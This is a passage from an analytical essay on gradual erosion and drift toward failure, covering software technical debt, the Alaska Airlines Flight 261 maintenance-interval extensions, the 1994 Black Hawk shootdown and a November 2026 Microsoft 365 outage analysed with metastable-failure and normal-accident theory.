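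These figures count mentions by people who already cared enough about erosion to discuss it online, so they are weak evidence of how often each cause operates. But they do suggest that erosion is not purely a matter of careless programming. In several accounts, the causes also reinforce each other. Developers tire of messy code and leave, taking their knowledge with them, and their replacements break rules they have never heard of.

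### When technical debt is a sound choice

In a 1992 report on a financial program, the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shortcuts in code to borrowing money. Imperfect code lets a team release sooner, as a loan lets a borrower spend sooner. The *principal* is the work of fixing the code, and the *interest* is the extra effort that every later change takes until it is fixed. Cunningham thought a little debt was useful if the team repaid it promptly.

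Suppose a shortcut saves 40 hours now, adds 2 hours to each later change and would take 50 hours to fix. If the company will retire the program after 10 more changes, the interest is only 20 hours and the team should never fix the shortcut. With 100 changes to come, the interest would be 200 hours. Fixing the shortcut immediately after the release leaves the team 10 hours worse off than if it had never taken it, which may be acceptable for an earlier release. After that, fixing it is worthwhile as long as more than 25 changes remain.

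The repair can grow while the team waits. If each change builds on the shortcut and adds 2 hours to the work of removing it, then after 25 changes the repair takes 100 hours, and it takes another 50 changes to save that much time. One developer in Li and colleagues' study described systems that are "stuck" because the cost of restructuring has become too high to contemplate.

Technical debt is therefore a sound choice when the team knows about the shortcut, can roughly estimate the extra work it will cause later, and will either repair the code or soon stop using it. That extra work arises only when somebody changes the code, so untidy code that nobody touches may cause none.

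The debt metaphor works less well for security and other properties that a program can lose all at once. The two missing lines caused Debian's maintainers no noticeable extra work for twenty months, and then users had to find and replace their keys. A shortcut that might break an invariant is therefore a poor choice of debt to take on, even if it barely affects day-to-day work.

Unnoticed erosion differs from deliberate debt because nobody weighed it against a benefit, and it isn't on any list of repairs. Many writers call both debt. Shore, in *Design Debt*, says that even the most disciplined team takes on some debt inadvertently, and likens it to credit card debt.

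Measurements of the interest on technical debt are fairly rough. Tornhill and Borg studied 39 commercial codebases in *Code Red* (2022). On average, issues took 124% longer to resolve in the files with the worst quality ratings than in healthy files, and the worst files had 15 times as many defects. Each file is rated separately, so the rating measures untidiness within files more than erosion of the architecture. Tornhill's company also sells the tool that produces the rating. Difficult tasks may be more common in bad files, in which case code quality doesn't explain all of the extra time.

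Le and colleagues (2021) studied architecture directly in ten open-source systems. They found that signs of decay helped predict which parts would later have more reported problems and changes. This supports the idea that technical debt accrues interest, but doesn't measure how much.

A survey with hundreds of respondents, described in the technology magazine Bits&Chips, found no correlation between a system's age and its technical debt. The proposed explanation is that the source of debt changes with age, from early guesses in young systems to growth in established ones and obsolete components in old ones. Another possibility is that companies had already scrapped the most indebted old systems, so the survey missed them.

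### Reversing erosion

Conformance checking is the most common remedy in Li and colleagues' review, mentioned in 20 of the 73 studies. A tool compares the code with written rules about which parts may depend on which. Such a rule could have forbidden the call from C to D in the six-module example. Somebody first has to work out which files belong to which part of the intended design, and nine studies report that this is hard, often because the documents or the people who knew the design are gone.

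Repair may need to change only a small part of the code. Monteiro (2014) found that a few code elements accounted for most of the violations in four open-source systems. In the six-module example, removing any one call from the finished loop brings the propagation cost back to 58%. But if somebody has since added a call from F to B, removing the call from F to A leaves the cost at 31/36, or 86%, because the five modules from B to F still form a loop. The longer a bad link stays, the more likely it is that someone will add others like it.

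Firefox's graphics module is a small example, where propagation cost jumped from 8.93% to 16.44% in version 18.0 and came down again in the next releases. Almossawi does not report what the developers did, so the recovery may not have been deliberate.

Shore advises teams to make small repairs to the design every day rather than stop for weeks to restructure it. One developer in the forum study described the drastic alternative of stopping all new work, writing a set of tests and redesigning the whole program. Mozilla's developers chose something close to that and spent years on it.

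Daily repair takes less effort, but it competes with more visible work. Researchers at Oregon State University found that open-source projects often neglected design problems and fixed bugs instead. Projects were more likely to correct design problems in their early stages, and the effort stalled as the projects matured and their code grew.

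## Alaska Airlines Flight 261: how safety margins drift

Preventive work also competes with more urgent work at an airline, because an aircraft in the hangar can't carry passengers. On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta to San Francisco, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A part in the tail had worn out. Since 1988, the airline had repeatedly lengthened the intervals at which its mechanics greased that part and checked it for wear. In *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that both sets of extensions contributed to the crash. The case has become a standard example of how an organisation drifts towards failure.

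### The jackscrew

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail, and its angle helps to keep the nose level. On the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-83, it sits on top of the tail fin and pivots on hinges near its rear edge. The front edge is held by a single jackscrew, a long steel screw that runs through a nut attached to the fin. A motor turns the screw, which moves up or down through the nut and changes the stabiliser's angle.

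The nut is made of a softer metal than the screw, so nearly all the wear occurs in the nut. When greased, the nut's threads should lose about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. In laboratory tests, ungreased samples wore roughly ten times as fast. The nut had two separate threads so that one could carry the load if the other broke, but wear thins both at once, and the designers had made no provision for losing both.

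Mechanics monitored the wear indirectly by measuring the *end play*, the movement between screw and nut when they pulled on the stabiliser with a special tool. A new assembly has an end play of 0.003 to 0.010 inch, and the limit was 0.040 inch. In September 1997 a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch on the aircraft that later crashed, and planned to replace the nut. Three days later another shift repeated the measurement five times, got 0.033 inch and cancelled the replacement. Both readings were within the limit. The inspector told investigators that he had wondered how much wear was left, with "another two years before you're going to check it again".

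The next check was due in March 2000. By the time of the crash, the aircraft had flown nearly 9,000 more hours and about 90% of the thickness of the nut's threads had worn away. The rest then sheared off. The NTSB found no effective grease where the screw met the nut, and a dried, claylike residue in the passage through which mechanics pump grease. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had merged with the aircraft's manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, estimated about four and a half hours.

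### How the intervals grew

Airlines group maintenance jobs into routine lettered inspections, from frequent A checks to thorough and much rarer C checks. The table shows how Alaska scheduled the two jackscrew jobs. "None found" means investigators could not establish what justification, if any, the airline had given.

| Job | Date | Interval in flight hours | Change | Justification accepted at the time |
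|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasing | March 1985 | 700 | | Original programme, approved by the regulator |
| | March 1987 | 500 | −29% | Shortened, to coincide with every B check |
| | July 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | None found; the airline had abolished B checks |
| | February 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | None found; A checks became less frequent |
| | December 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | None found; A checks became less frequent again |
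| | July 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | +59% | Manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours or 15 months |
| Wear check | March 1985 | 5,000 | | Original programme, approved by the regulator |
| | July 1988 | about 6,400 (26 months) | +28% | None found |
| | April 1996 | about 9,550 (30 months) | +49% | Records of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40 |

Several of these extensions were side effects of other decisions. Greasing stayed at every eighth A check from 1988 to 1996, while the A checks themselves moved from every 125 hours to every 200. The wear check stayed at every second C check throughout, even as the C checks moved further apart. When the airline reviewed its C checks in 1996, it exempted two greasing jobs from the longer interval because mechanics had found defects in those areas. The jackscrew had no such history and was not exempted. The NTSB objected that a lack of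 recorded problems is not enough to justify checking a critical part less often.

The manufacturer's recommended interval had grown even more. The original 1964 documents for the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours. The first maintenance plans for airlines allowed 600 to 900 hours, and the 1996 plan allowed 3,600. The people who set the 3,600-hour interval did not consider the earlier recommendation or consult the design engineers. Alaska's 2,550 hours therefore looked cautious beside the manufacturer's latest figure, although it was about three to four times the interval in the first maintenance plans.

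The switch from flight hours to months hid part of the change. Going from 26 to 30 months looks like a 15% extension, but Alaska's aircraft were also flying more, about 318 hours a month instead of 246. If the airline had kept the wear check at 26 months, the interval would still have grown from 6,400 to about 8,300 hours. So about 60% of the increase came from busier aircraft, without anybody deciding to check the jackscrew less often.

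Greasing every eight months seems to have been enough when mechanics did it properly, since only three of Alaska's 34 jackscrews wore quickly. The longer intervals mainly left less room for mistakes. If a mechanic missed one greasing under the 1987 schedule, the jackscrew went 1,000 hours without fresh grease. Under the 1996 schedule it went about 5,100 hours, and the next wear check was also further away. If Alaska had followed the manufacturer's interval for wear checks, which was then 7,000 or 7,200 hours, someone would have measured the worn nut at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

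The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, had accepted the extensions. Carol Carmody, the safety board's acting chairwoman, said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002).

### Why the steps tend to go one way

Small changes do little harm if they are as likely to add to a margin as to reduce it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives a reason to expect that they will mostly reduce it. He pictures an organisation's way of working as a point that can move within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, and the staff have more work than they can accept if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

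Managers push work away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures push work towards the third. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a fluid. Safety campaigns push the other way, but they must be continuous because the pressures of cost and effort never stop.

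Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Various departments and companies had made decisions about the ship's equipment, loads, passenger numbers and timetable, each trying to save money in its own area. None of them could easily see how much the ship's safety depended on what the others had decided.

Alaska's longer intervals fit this account, since they saved labour and time in the hangar. But the dates and hours alone don't show that the airline lengthened the intervals for that reason.

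In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how engineers came to regard damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets as normal. Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and treated that amount of damage as normal when they assessed later flights. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them. Vaughan called this acceptance of damage the *normalisation of deviance*, and stressed that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules.

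An earlier, similar decision to accept more wear in the jackscrew is harder to criticise. Its designers at Douglas, McDonnell Douglas's predecessor, had expected an end play of 0.0265 inch after 30,000 hours, the part's full service life. In 1966 airlines found nuts wearing at about six times the normal 0.001 inch per 1,000 hours, and Douglas responded by allowing 0.040 inch, after testing whether the larger gap would make the tail vibrate dangerously. It also hardened the screws. Accepting a deviation is ordinary engineering if somebody has checked the new limit against the ways the part can fail.

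Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, did much to make Flight 261 a standard case. In his book *Drift into Failure*, he argues that organisations drift because people do their normal work under competition and scarcity, and that the bodies meant to protect them can take part. The FAA did so when it approved Alaska's intervals. Dekker (2011) also used the accident in an article on complexity, which stresses that small contributions can have large effects and that attempts to control a complex system have unpredictable results.

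John Goglia, a member of the safety board, took a simpler view. "This was a maintenance accident", he wrote in a statement quoted in Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*. His view is compatible with drift, which explains why one badly done job was so dangerous but not why the mechanic did it badly. Proper greasing would probably have prevented the crash whatever the intervals, and a shorter wear-check interval would probably have revealed the poor greasing in time. Boeing, which had an interest in stressing the airline's part, blamed both the lack of grease and the airline's extended wear-check interval in its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*.

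### Moving and fixed baselines

Like the engineers who timed the web service in the earlier example, Alaska's planners and NASA's engineers judged each step by comparing it with the last one accepted. Suppose a rule allows each new interval to exceed the previous one by a fraction r. Starting from I₀, the interval after n steps can be as long as

Iₙ = I₀(1 + r)ⁿ

which has no upper limit. Ten steps of 20% multiply the interval by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2. Starting from 500 hours, that gives about 3,100 hours, more than Alaska ever reached.

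Alaska's maintenance programme had a rule of this kind from 1995. The airline could lengthen the interval between routine checks by up to 10% of its current length without asking the FAA, if it kept data to justify the change. Eight such extensions would more than double the interval. The rule did not cause the crash, because the extensions of 1996 were larger than 10% and the FAA accepted them. But the FAA didn't hold the airline to a fixed reference either. It accepted the last greasing interval because the manufacturer had lengthened its recommended interval.

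With a fixed baseline, everyone compares the new interval with the first one:

Iₙ ≤ I₀(1 + R)

where R is the total increase allowed. If I₀ is 500 hours and R is 20%, the interval can never exceed 600 hours, however many times the airline revises it. Somebody who wants a longer interval has to argue for the whole increase at once.

This works only if the baseline was safe. When the DC-9 entered service in 1965, Douglas recommended no regular wear checks at all, because it expected the jackscrew to last 30,000 hours. Keeping to that recommendation would have been worse than any of Alaska's later schedules. A fixed baseline can also be too strict if experience shows that the original engineers were overcautious.

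It is better, where possible, to fix the limit by the point of failure. According to the NTSB, engineers normally set inspection intervals so that a growing defect will face at least two inspections before the part fails. The board's analysis showed that the nut's threads would begin to slip at about 0.093 inch of wear. Suppose a mechanic passes a nut at the limit of 0.040 inch, and it then wears at 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours, the average rate on the accident aircraft after its last check. If end play measures the wear accurately, the time to failure is

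(0.093 − 0.040) / 0.012 × 1,000 ≈ 4,400 hours

so the interval should be no longer than about 2,200 hours. After the crash the FAA set it at 2,000. A nut on a Hawaiian Airlines aircraft, whose grease contained abrasive grit, had worn at 0.015 inch per 1,000 hours. At that rate the longest safe interval falls to about 1,770 hours, and the board did indeed doubt that 2,000 was short enough. The previous interval does not appear anywhere in this calculation, so no series of earlier extensions can affect the answer.

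### Practical drift: the Black Hawk shootdown

A baseline helps when there is a number to compare with it. Snook's *Friendly Fire* describes drift in which several groups changed their practices separately, and the danger came from how those practices combined. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. After almost two years of investigation, no single culprit had emerged.

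The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. Written procedures specified which radio frequencies and identification codes aircraft should use inside the zone, and fighters were supposed to search it before anyone else entered. The crew of a radar plane, called an AWACS, monitored the traffic.

Over three years, each group adapted these arrangements to its own work. The helicopter crews made frequent short trips into the zone and stayed on the frequency for aircraft outside it. They also kept using the outside identification code, apparently unaware that a different one applied inside. Their missions often started early, so they got used to entering before the fighters had searched the area. The AWACS crews got used to helicopters disappearing behind mountains and reappearing later, and did not follow them closely. These adaptations worked while fighters and helicopters rarely met.

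On the morning of the shootdown, the fighters and the helicopters met. The fighter pilots expected an empty zone, got no reliable friendly signal and could not hear the helicopters on their radios. They flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and fired, and nobody on the AWACS stopped them.

Snook calls this *practical drift*, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". It does little harm while the groups work apart. The danger comes when they suddenly depend on each other, because each group has changed its own practice but assumes that the others still follow the written rules. (Perrow's theory of normal accidents also concerns unexpected interactions, but it blames the structure of the system more than its gradual change.)

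Reviewing the groups one at a time might not have revealed the problem, since each had a workable routine. Somebody needed to compare the routines, for example by asking a helicopter crew and a fighter crew which frequency they would use at the same place and time. OpenSSL and Linux had a similar mismatch over process IDs.

### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

All these accounts start from an accident and work backwards. Nearly every organisation changes its practices in small steps, and after a disaster an investigator can pick out the steps that seem to have led to it. Without a disaster, people may call the same steps efficiency. A theory that can describe any history as drift doesn't explain much. Rasmussen himself observed that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one.

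Some of the evidence from Flight 261 supports this objection. In December 1997 Alaska began using a different grease on the jackscrew, without monitoring the results or getting several of the signatures its own procedures required. The NTSB ruled out the new grease as a cause, and in tests it allowed less wear than the old one, even though the way Alaska introduced it closely fits the pattern of drift. The accident also did not happen at the airline with the longest interval between wear checks for this family of aircraft. Alaska's interval was the second longest.

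Some evidence even favoured longer intervals. In 1991 McDonnell Douglas published results from 21 operators in a letter. On average, DC-9 operators greased the jackscrew every 1,329 hours and MD-80 operators every 804, yet the DC-9 nuts wore slightly more slowly. A manager could reasonably have concluded that frequent greasing made little difference, although the averages came mostly from jackscrews that were being greased and so were little guide to what would happen if a mechanic missed a greasing. In the same letter, McDonnell Douglas repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours. Alaska's own interval was 1,200 hours when it received the letter.

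So the airline had a fixed baseline in its files more than eight years before the crash. This is the best reply to the claim that drift is visible only in hindsight. People could see that the interval was twice the recommended one, and later four times as long, without knowing about the accident. They could not have known whether that would lead to a crash, but a theory of drift only has to predict that margins will shrink and that organisations with smaller margins will have more failures.

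Testing the first prediction requires measuring the margin. In *Extending maintenance intervals*, McGregor defends longer intervals as a legitimate choice in hard economic times, but says that they require more thorough monitoring, "without which failure drift is invisible". Alaska's monitoring was poor. Until July 2000, mechanics did not have to record wear measurements that were within the limit, so an airline might not have the figures to calculate how fast a nut was wearing. The measurements could also be wrong by up to 0.030 inch, three-quarters of the permitted end play.

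More equipment does not necessarily solve this. *Drift and Vulnerability in a Complex Technical System* (2003) examines the loss of a Super Puma helicopter in September 1997, in which 12 people died. The helicopter's mechanical health monitoring system did not detect the coming failure, and maintenance staff had been struggling to interpret its unreliable output.

Testing the second prediction requires studying organisations that had no accident as well as those that did. In 1996, a researcher could have ranked every airline with these aircraft by how far its greasing interval exceeded the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours. The theory would predict that the airlines with the longest intervals would later find more badly worn nuts, after allowing for the age and use of their aircraft. Worn nuts are a better measure than crashes because they are more common and mechanics can find them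 before anyone is hurt.

Warnings from people inside the system are weaker evidence, but they come before the outcome. On 12 November 1999, eleven weeks before the crash, the FAA supervisor overseeing Alaska asked for more inspectors. Without them, he wrote, "the risk of incidents or accidents at Alaska Airlines is heightened". He turned out to be right, although he was writing about the FAA's staffing and not about jackscrews. A supervisor who wants more staff also has a reason to stress the danger. To judge how much weight to give such a warning, we would need to know how many similar memos were followed by no accident.

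## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: normal accidents in tightly coupled systems

Alaska's margin shrank over more than a decade of revised schedules, but a computer system can lose part of its margin in a single update, and nobody may notice until the load nears the new limit. On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed around the world because of an update installed in July. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it one of the biggest outages in the history of Microsoft 365, the company's package of online office services. Hospitals, police departments and schools were among those looking for workarounds, according to a news report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Microsoft Outage*.

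The outage is relevant here because a locally valid change combined with routine events to bring down a whole system. Microsoft insisted that AI had not caused the failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, so it doesn't belong with the production failures that people have blamed on AI-written code.

### From the July update to the collapse

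Connections to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft services pass through network gateway servers. The July update changed Windows on these servers only. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes it as a fix but does not name the problem. The update passed its load tests, then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The update contained a *latent defect*, a fault that does no harm until particular conditions arise. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026) lists three such conditions. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity by nearly 14%. (The preliminary report had attributed the reduction to an unrelated fault.) Teams, the chat and meeting service, had shifted its traffic to the Exchange gateways. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers all three normal, even in combination, and says they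 would have caused no disruption without the defect.

The Teams traffic had moved automatically about 15 hours earlier, during the evening in New York, so the three conditions did not coincide at the gateways until the next working day. When servers began to lock up, the system rerouted their traffic to servers that still worked, and those locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

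CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* summarises a reconstruction of the collapse by Doug Madory of the network company Infoblox, based on internet traffic measurements. He puts the start at about 17:35 UTC, 75 minutes after the time Microsoft gives. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were handling less than half their usual traffic. Within an hour, total Exchange traffic had fallen by 84%. Both starting times could be right if the first servers to fail caused only scattered problems.

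### Why the load tests missed the defect

The defect caused *lock contention*, in which tasks have to wait because many need the same shared data at once. A lock lets only one task use the data at a time, so that tasks do not overwrite each other's work. On the gateways, the contention occurred in an internal Windows process and exhausted the server's processor and memory, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*. Contention is worse on machines with more cores, the units of a processor that each run one task at a time, but the load tests had focused on machines with fewer.

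Suppose, for example, that each request takes 10 milliseconds of work and holds the lock for 0.25 milliseconds of that time. The lock can then serve at most 4,000 requests per second, however many cores the machine has. A machine with 16 cores can process only 1,600 requests per second, which keeps the lock busy 40% of the time. A machine with 64 cores could process 6,400, so the lock becomes the bottleneck and requests queue for it.

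In this example, no amount of test traffic would reveal the problem on the 16-core machine, because it would run out of cores first. More than three months of normal service were also weak evidence of safety, since the update had run only under the loads that happened to occur.

### How the failure spread

A second invented example shows how a hidden loss of capacity can allow routine events to cause a collapse. One hundred servers share 70 units of load at the daily peak. A healthy server locks up if it carries more than 1 unit, but the defect lowers that limit to 0.85. Maintenance then removes 14 servers, and traffic from another service adds 5% to the load. The last column gives the number of servers that could fail before the others exceeded their limit.

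| Situation | Servers running | Total load | Limit per server | Load per server | Failures the rest could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 30 |
| After the update | 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.700 | 17 |
| Maintenance begins | 86 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.814 | 3 |
| Extra traffic arrives | 86 | 73.5 | 0.85 | 0.855 | none, already over the limit |
| Same conditions without the defect | 86 | 73.5 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 12 |

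The update removes almost half of the margin, but the load on each server stays at 0.700, so anyone watching the load sees no change. With 87 servers running, each would carry 0.845 units and nothing would fail, but with 86, each would be over the limit.

Real servers never carry exactly equal loads, so one locks up first. Its traffic moves to the other 85, which then carry 0.865 units each. After ten failures the load per server is 0.967. After thirteen it is 1.007, which would overload even servers without the defect, so switching off the defect alone would no longer stop the cascade.

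Rerouting is still a sensible design, since it would have absorbed up to 17 failures before the maintenance, but it keeps all the load in the system even when there is no longer room for it. If each server had rejected anything above 0.85 units, the 86 servers would have handled 73.1 units and rejected 0.4, about 0.5% of the traffic. The engineers would have had to know that the limit was 0.85, because a safeguard set to the old limit of 1 would have done nothing until after the servers had locked up.

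### Why recovery took so long

Microsoft can normally deal with a bad change by rolling back to the previous version, releasing the change to a few users first (which it calls flighting) or switching off the code with a setting called a feature flag. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whom Constantin quotes, said these methods could not quickly revert a bug that was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the affected Windows code's earlier behaviour, and began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the disruption began.

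Restarting the servers was not enough, because people's devices kept trying to connect and the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back. Madory found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while connections carrying a response fell by about 73%. Engineers therefore brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

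In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call a failure *metastable* if a trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. They treat the loop as the root cause because many different triggers can start it.

A simple model gives the conditions. Let K be the system's capacity and L its normal load, and suppose that repeated attempts multiply the load by a when requests fail. If L is greater than K, the system is overloaded from the start. If L is below K/a, it can recover without help, because it has room for the repeated attempts as well. Between the two, where

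K/a < L < K

the system runs well until something disturbs it, and then stays down. Bronson and colleagues call this the *vulnerable* state and observe that operators often choose to run there because it is more efficient. (Rasmussen would recognise the pressure.)

If each extra connection attempt used as much capacity as ordinary traffic, a would be 1.68. An attempt probably uses less, so this figure overstates the effect. In the server example, 100 healthy servers have a capacity K of 100, so K/a is about 60 and a load of 70 is vulnerable even before the update. With the defect and 86 servers, K falls to 73.1 and K/a to about 44. Engineers would have to hold back enough traffic to bring the load, not counting repeated attempts, below about 44. They could then let more in slowly, as long as the total stayed below 73.1.

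Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched published incident reports for such cases. Their paper, *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describes 22 failures at 11 organisations and attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to this pattern. It distinguishes triggers that add load from triggers that remove capacity, and loops that create more work from loops that make the system less able to do it. Microsoft's outage had all four: Teams and the daily peak added load, maintenance removed capacity, repeated connections created more work, and each locked server left fewer to share the work.

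The theory explains the recovery better than the collapse. In the example, the servers initially fail because they have too little capacity, even without retries. The real outage also differs from a pure metastable failure, which engineers can end by temporarily reducing the load, without correcting any code. The defect was still on the gateways when restarting them failed. Traffic began to recover at about 11:20 UTC, long after the American peak had passed, which suggests a feedback loop. But engineers had started installing the fix four hours before the recovery began, so the timing alone can't show how long the outage would have lasted if they had held back the traffic and left the defect in place.

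### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have asked why these events could combine at all. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but operators took a light in the control room to mean that it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

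Perrow argued that two features make such accidents inevitable in some systems. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that are hard to see as they happen. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few alternative ways to do the job. Operators therefore can't understand a failure at once, and it spreads before they can work it out. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

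The number of combinations makes this more plausible. A system with 50 unusual but harmless conditions, such as maintenance or diverted traffic, has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Suppose heavy maintenance falls on one working day in 20 and diverted traffic on one in 50. If they are independent, they coincide on one working day in 1,000, or about once in four years. Testers could easily decide this pair wasn't worth testing. But if even a few dozen of the other pairs are equally rare and dangerous, one of them will occur every month or two.

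Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts and connections, and so create new ways to fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant flow, melting some of the fuel. Hochstein (2026) made a similar point about software in *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, less than three months before Microsoft's outage. He lists subsystems added for reliability among the unavoidable sources of complexity. He also names saturation, in which a system runs out of some resource, as one of the main areas of major incidents.

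Much of this fits the Microsoft case. Teams and Exchange affected each other through the gateways, rerouting spread the failure, and the collapse took minutes. Exchange Online had no other route because it cannot switch to a different gateway "for scale reasons", as Office Watch notes. The spare servers gave little protection because they ran the same code. Redundancy works well when failures are independent, but a shared defect makes servers likely to fail together.

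In other respects the outage fits Perrow's theory poorly. Perrow distinguished accidents in which failures interact unexpectedly from those in which one failure leads to others in a foreseeable sequence. Engineers have long known that rerouting can overload healthy machines, so the cascade was foreseeable even if its trigger was not. Of the three conditions, the Teams shift and the daily peak were not failures, and the maintenance was planned. Microsoft also traced the outage to one defect. A load test on the newer machines with realistic traffic would probably have found it, so the outage does not look like an accident that nobody could have prevented.

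Preventing this accident would still leave thousands of other combinations, as Perrow could point out, but some measures work against many of them at once. A server that rejects excess traffic is protected whether the excess comes from maintenance, Teams or something nobody has thought of. Working barriers between regions would also have limited the damage, whatever the cause.

### High-reliability organisations

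In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company that ran a nuclear plant, all of which seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow expected. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, crews trained constantly, several people watched the same operation, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Authority followed rank in quiet periods and moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge when work became hectic.

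Perrow had thought this combination nearly impossible to sustain. He argued that complex systems need people on the spot to make their own decisions, while tightly coupled systems need everyone to follow central instructions exactly. The Berkeley group replied that the crews did both, at different times.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using the safety record of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because nobody had started a nuclear war by accident and the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. The table lists some of the disagreements Sagan identified and what the Microsoft case adds to each.

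| Question | High-reliability researchers | Perrow | Microsoft's outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can good management prevent serious accidents? | Largely, with enough care and resources | Not indefinitely in complex, tightly coupled systems | A better load test would probably have prevented this one |
| Does redundancy help? | Yes, backups make an unreliable part safer | Often, but it adds complexity and can hide faults | The backups shared the defect, and rerouting overloaded them |
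| Do organisations learn from experience? | Yes, from incidents, training and simulation | Only partly, because people misread events or avoid blame | Microsoft reported within eight days, but some repairs run into 2027 |

Sagan found many near misses. In January 1968, for example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the US radar station at Thule in Greenland. Bombers flew there partly so that their crews could report whether an attack had destroyed the station if it went silent. If a bomb had exploded or the aircraft had hit the station, commanders might have seen what they expected to see in a Soviet attack. The flights were an extra check on the warning system, but they also added a new way for it to give a false warning.

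Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record of near misses better than high-reliability theory did, although he had at first expected the opposite. A high-reliability researcher can answer that near misses are also evidence of success, because something stopped them from becoming disasters. Whether that is right depends on whether the safeguards worked as intended or the people involved were lucky, and Sagan thought luck had played a large part.

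In 1994, La Porte and Rochlin objected to treating the two positions as rivals. They said they had asked how some organisations manage dangerous work so well, and had never claimed that good management could prevent every accident. This makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Careful practice may lower the rate of accidents in a given system, while the system's structure limits how low the rate can go.

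### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow placed dams, universities, nuclear plants and other systems on a chart of complexity and coupling, and admitted that he had relied on his own judgement. This leaves the theory open to circular reasoning, since somebody can call a system complex because it had an accident and then explain the accident by its complexity. A long safe period doesn't refute the theory, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run may not have happened yet.

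Experts also classify the same system differently. Marais, Dulac and Leveson argued in 2004 that the operations the Berkeley group studied were mostly neither very complex nor tightly coupled by Perrow's definitions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a plane that can't land can usually go round and try again. If they are right, good results on carriers are weak evidence of how systems without such slack will perform.

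In 2001, Frederick Wolf made one of the few attempts to test Perrow's theory statistically. He compared US oil refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous chemicals. This supports Perrow, but more complex refineries may also have more equipment that can leak, which would produce the same result without any unexpected interactions.

Propagation cost, the measure used on Mozilla and Firefox, would not capture the coupling that mattered here, even though software should be easier to measure because its files and connections are all on record. The gateway servers could fail together just by sharing traffic, without calling each other's code.

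The last column of the server table is a better measure of this kind of coupling. It falls from 30 to 17 to 3 before anything fails, and engineers can calculate it without waiting for an accident. But it covers only one way of failing, and it depends on knowing accurately the load at which a server locks up. Engineers can measure that load by increasing the traffic to a few production machines until they slow down. They have to repeat the measurement after each update, because a figure from before July would still have shown room for 12 more failures when the cascade began.

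## SlopCodeBench: coding agents extending their own programs

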